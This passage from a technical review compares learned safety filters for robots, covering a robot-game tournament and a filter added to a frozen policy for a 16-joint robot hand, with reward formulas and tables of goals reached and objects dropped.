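| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |

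In the symmetric game, adding the filter made every rival safer without changing its win rate much. A violation loses the game, so a safer robot should have won more often if it otherwise played equally well. In the asymmetric game, three of the four rivals won substantially less often with the filter, and one of those three became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves in some states, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

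S2C also did well against reckless opponents. In the symmetric tournament, its strongest opponent beat it by 11 percentage points (wins minus losses), while the other methods lost to their strongest opponents by 54 to 75 points. Against a human, a real robot running S2C completed its task in seven of ten rounds as attacker and seven of ten as defender. The best rival completed five as attacker and six as defender, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

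These results are good evidence for using the same filter in training and in matches. Wu and colleagues did not report how often the filter corrected S2C's policy. They also did not test the policy without the filter, so its skill may depend on the filter.

### A filter added to a finished policy

Training through a filter is not always practical, because the policy may already exist and be slow to retrain. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, added a filter to a frozen policy for a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand had to turn and move an object into one position after another without dropping it. Training the policy took at least 28 hours per object, and training the filter took about four.

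The filter adds a correction $\delta$ to every proposed action. During training, it receives the following reward for each step on which the hand still holds the object:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2 / 16}.$$

A larger $w$ penalizes corrections more heavily. If the filter changes every joint's command by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the reward is 0.98 with $w = 0.5$ and about 0.93 with $w = 2$. The filter trains on a range of $w$ values and takes $w$ as an input, so a user can adjust its caution without retraining.

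With $w = 0.5$ and a motion-capture system to track the object, the real hand attempted 300 goals per object.

| Object | Goals reached, without → with filter | Drops, without → with filter | Average correction, share of action limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 297 → 292 | 2 → 0 | 8.5% |
| Rubber duck | 291 → 262 | 7 → 2 | 15.4% |
| Knife | 288 → 281 | 4 → 1 | 9.3% |
| Wineglass | 266 → 263 | 3 → 1 | 8.9% |

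Overall, the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%, and drops fell from 16 to 4. The hand missed between three and four extra goals for each drop the filter prevented. That could be worthwhile for a fragile object such as a wineglass, but not for a rubber duck, which accounted for two-thirds of the lost goals. The average number of goals reached before the first drop rose from 31.8 to 42.9 in runs of 50.

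Because the filter can make small corrections at every step, the size of its corrections is more informative than how often it intervenes. But size alone does not determine how much task performance falls. In simulated tests with the duck, the new filter and a rival that searched for a safe action close to the proposed one changed actions by similar amounts, 15.3% and 17.2%. Drop rates were also similar, at 4.5% and 4.8% of goals, but the hand reached 91.3% of goals with the new filter and 82.0% with the rival.

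Removing this filter restores the original policy, which never learned to depend on it. But the policy also cannot learn to work around the filter's corrections. The filter is not given the current goal and receives no reward for reaching it, so it can resist a movement that the task requires. Chuang and colleagues did not train the policy further with the filter in place, though doing so might recover some of the lost goals.

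The filter's benefits and drawbacks changed on tasks outside the training conditions. When the arm swung the hand around as the hand rotated an object, the hand kept its grip in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 without it. At one difficult position, however, the filter sometimes kept the lightbulb secure but prevented the hand from turning it. When the task was to pick up the duck and stand it upright, the hand succeeded in seven of ten trials without the filter and three of ten with it, at $w = 1.5$.
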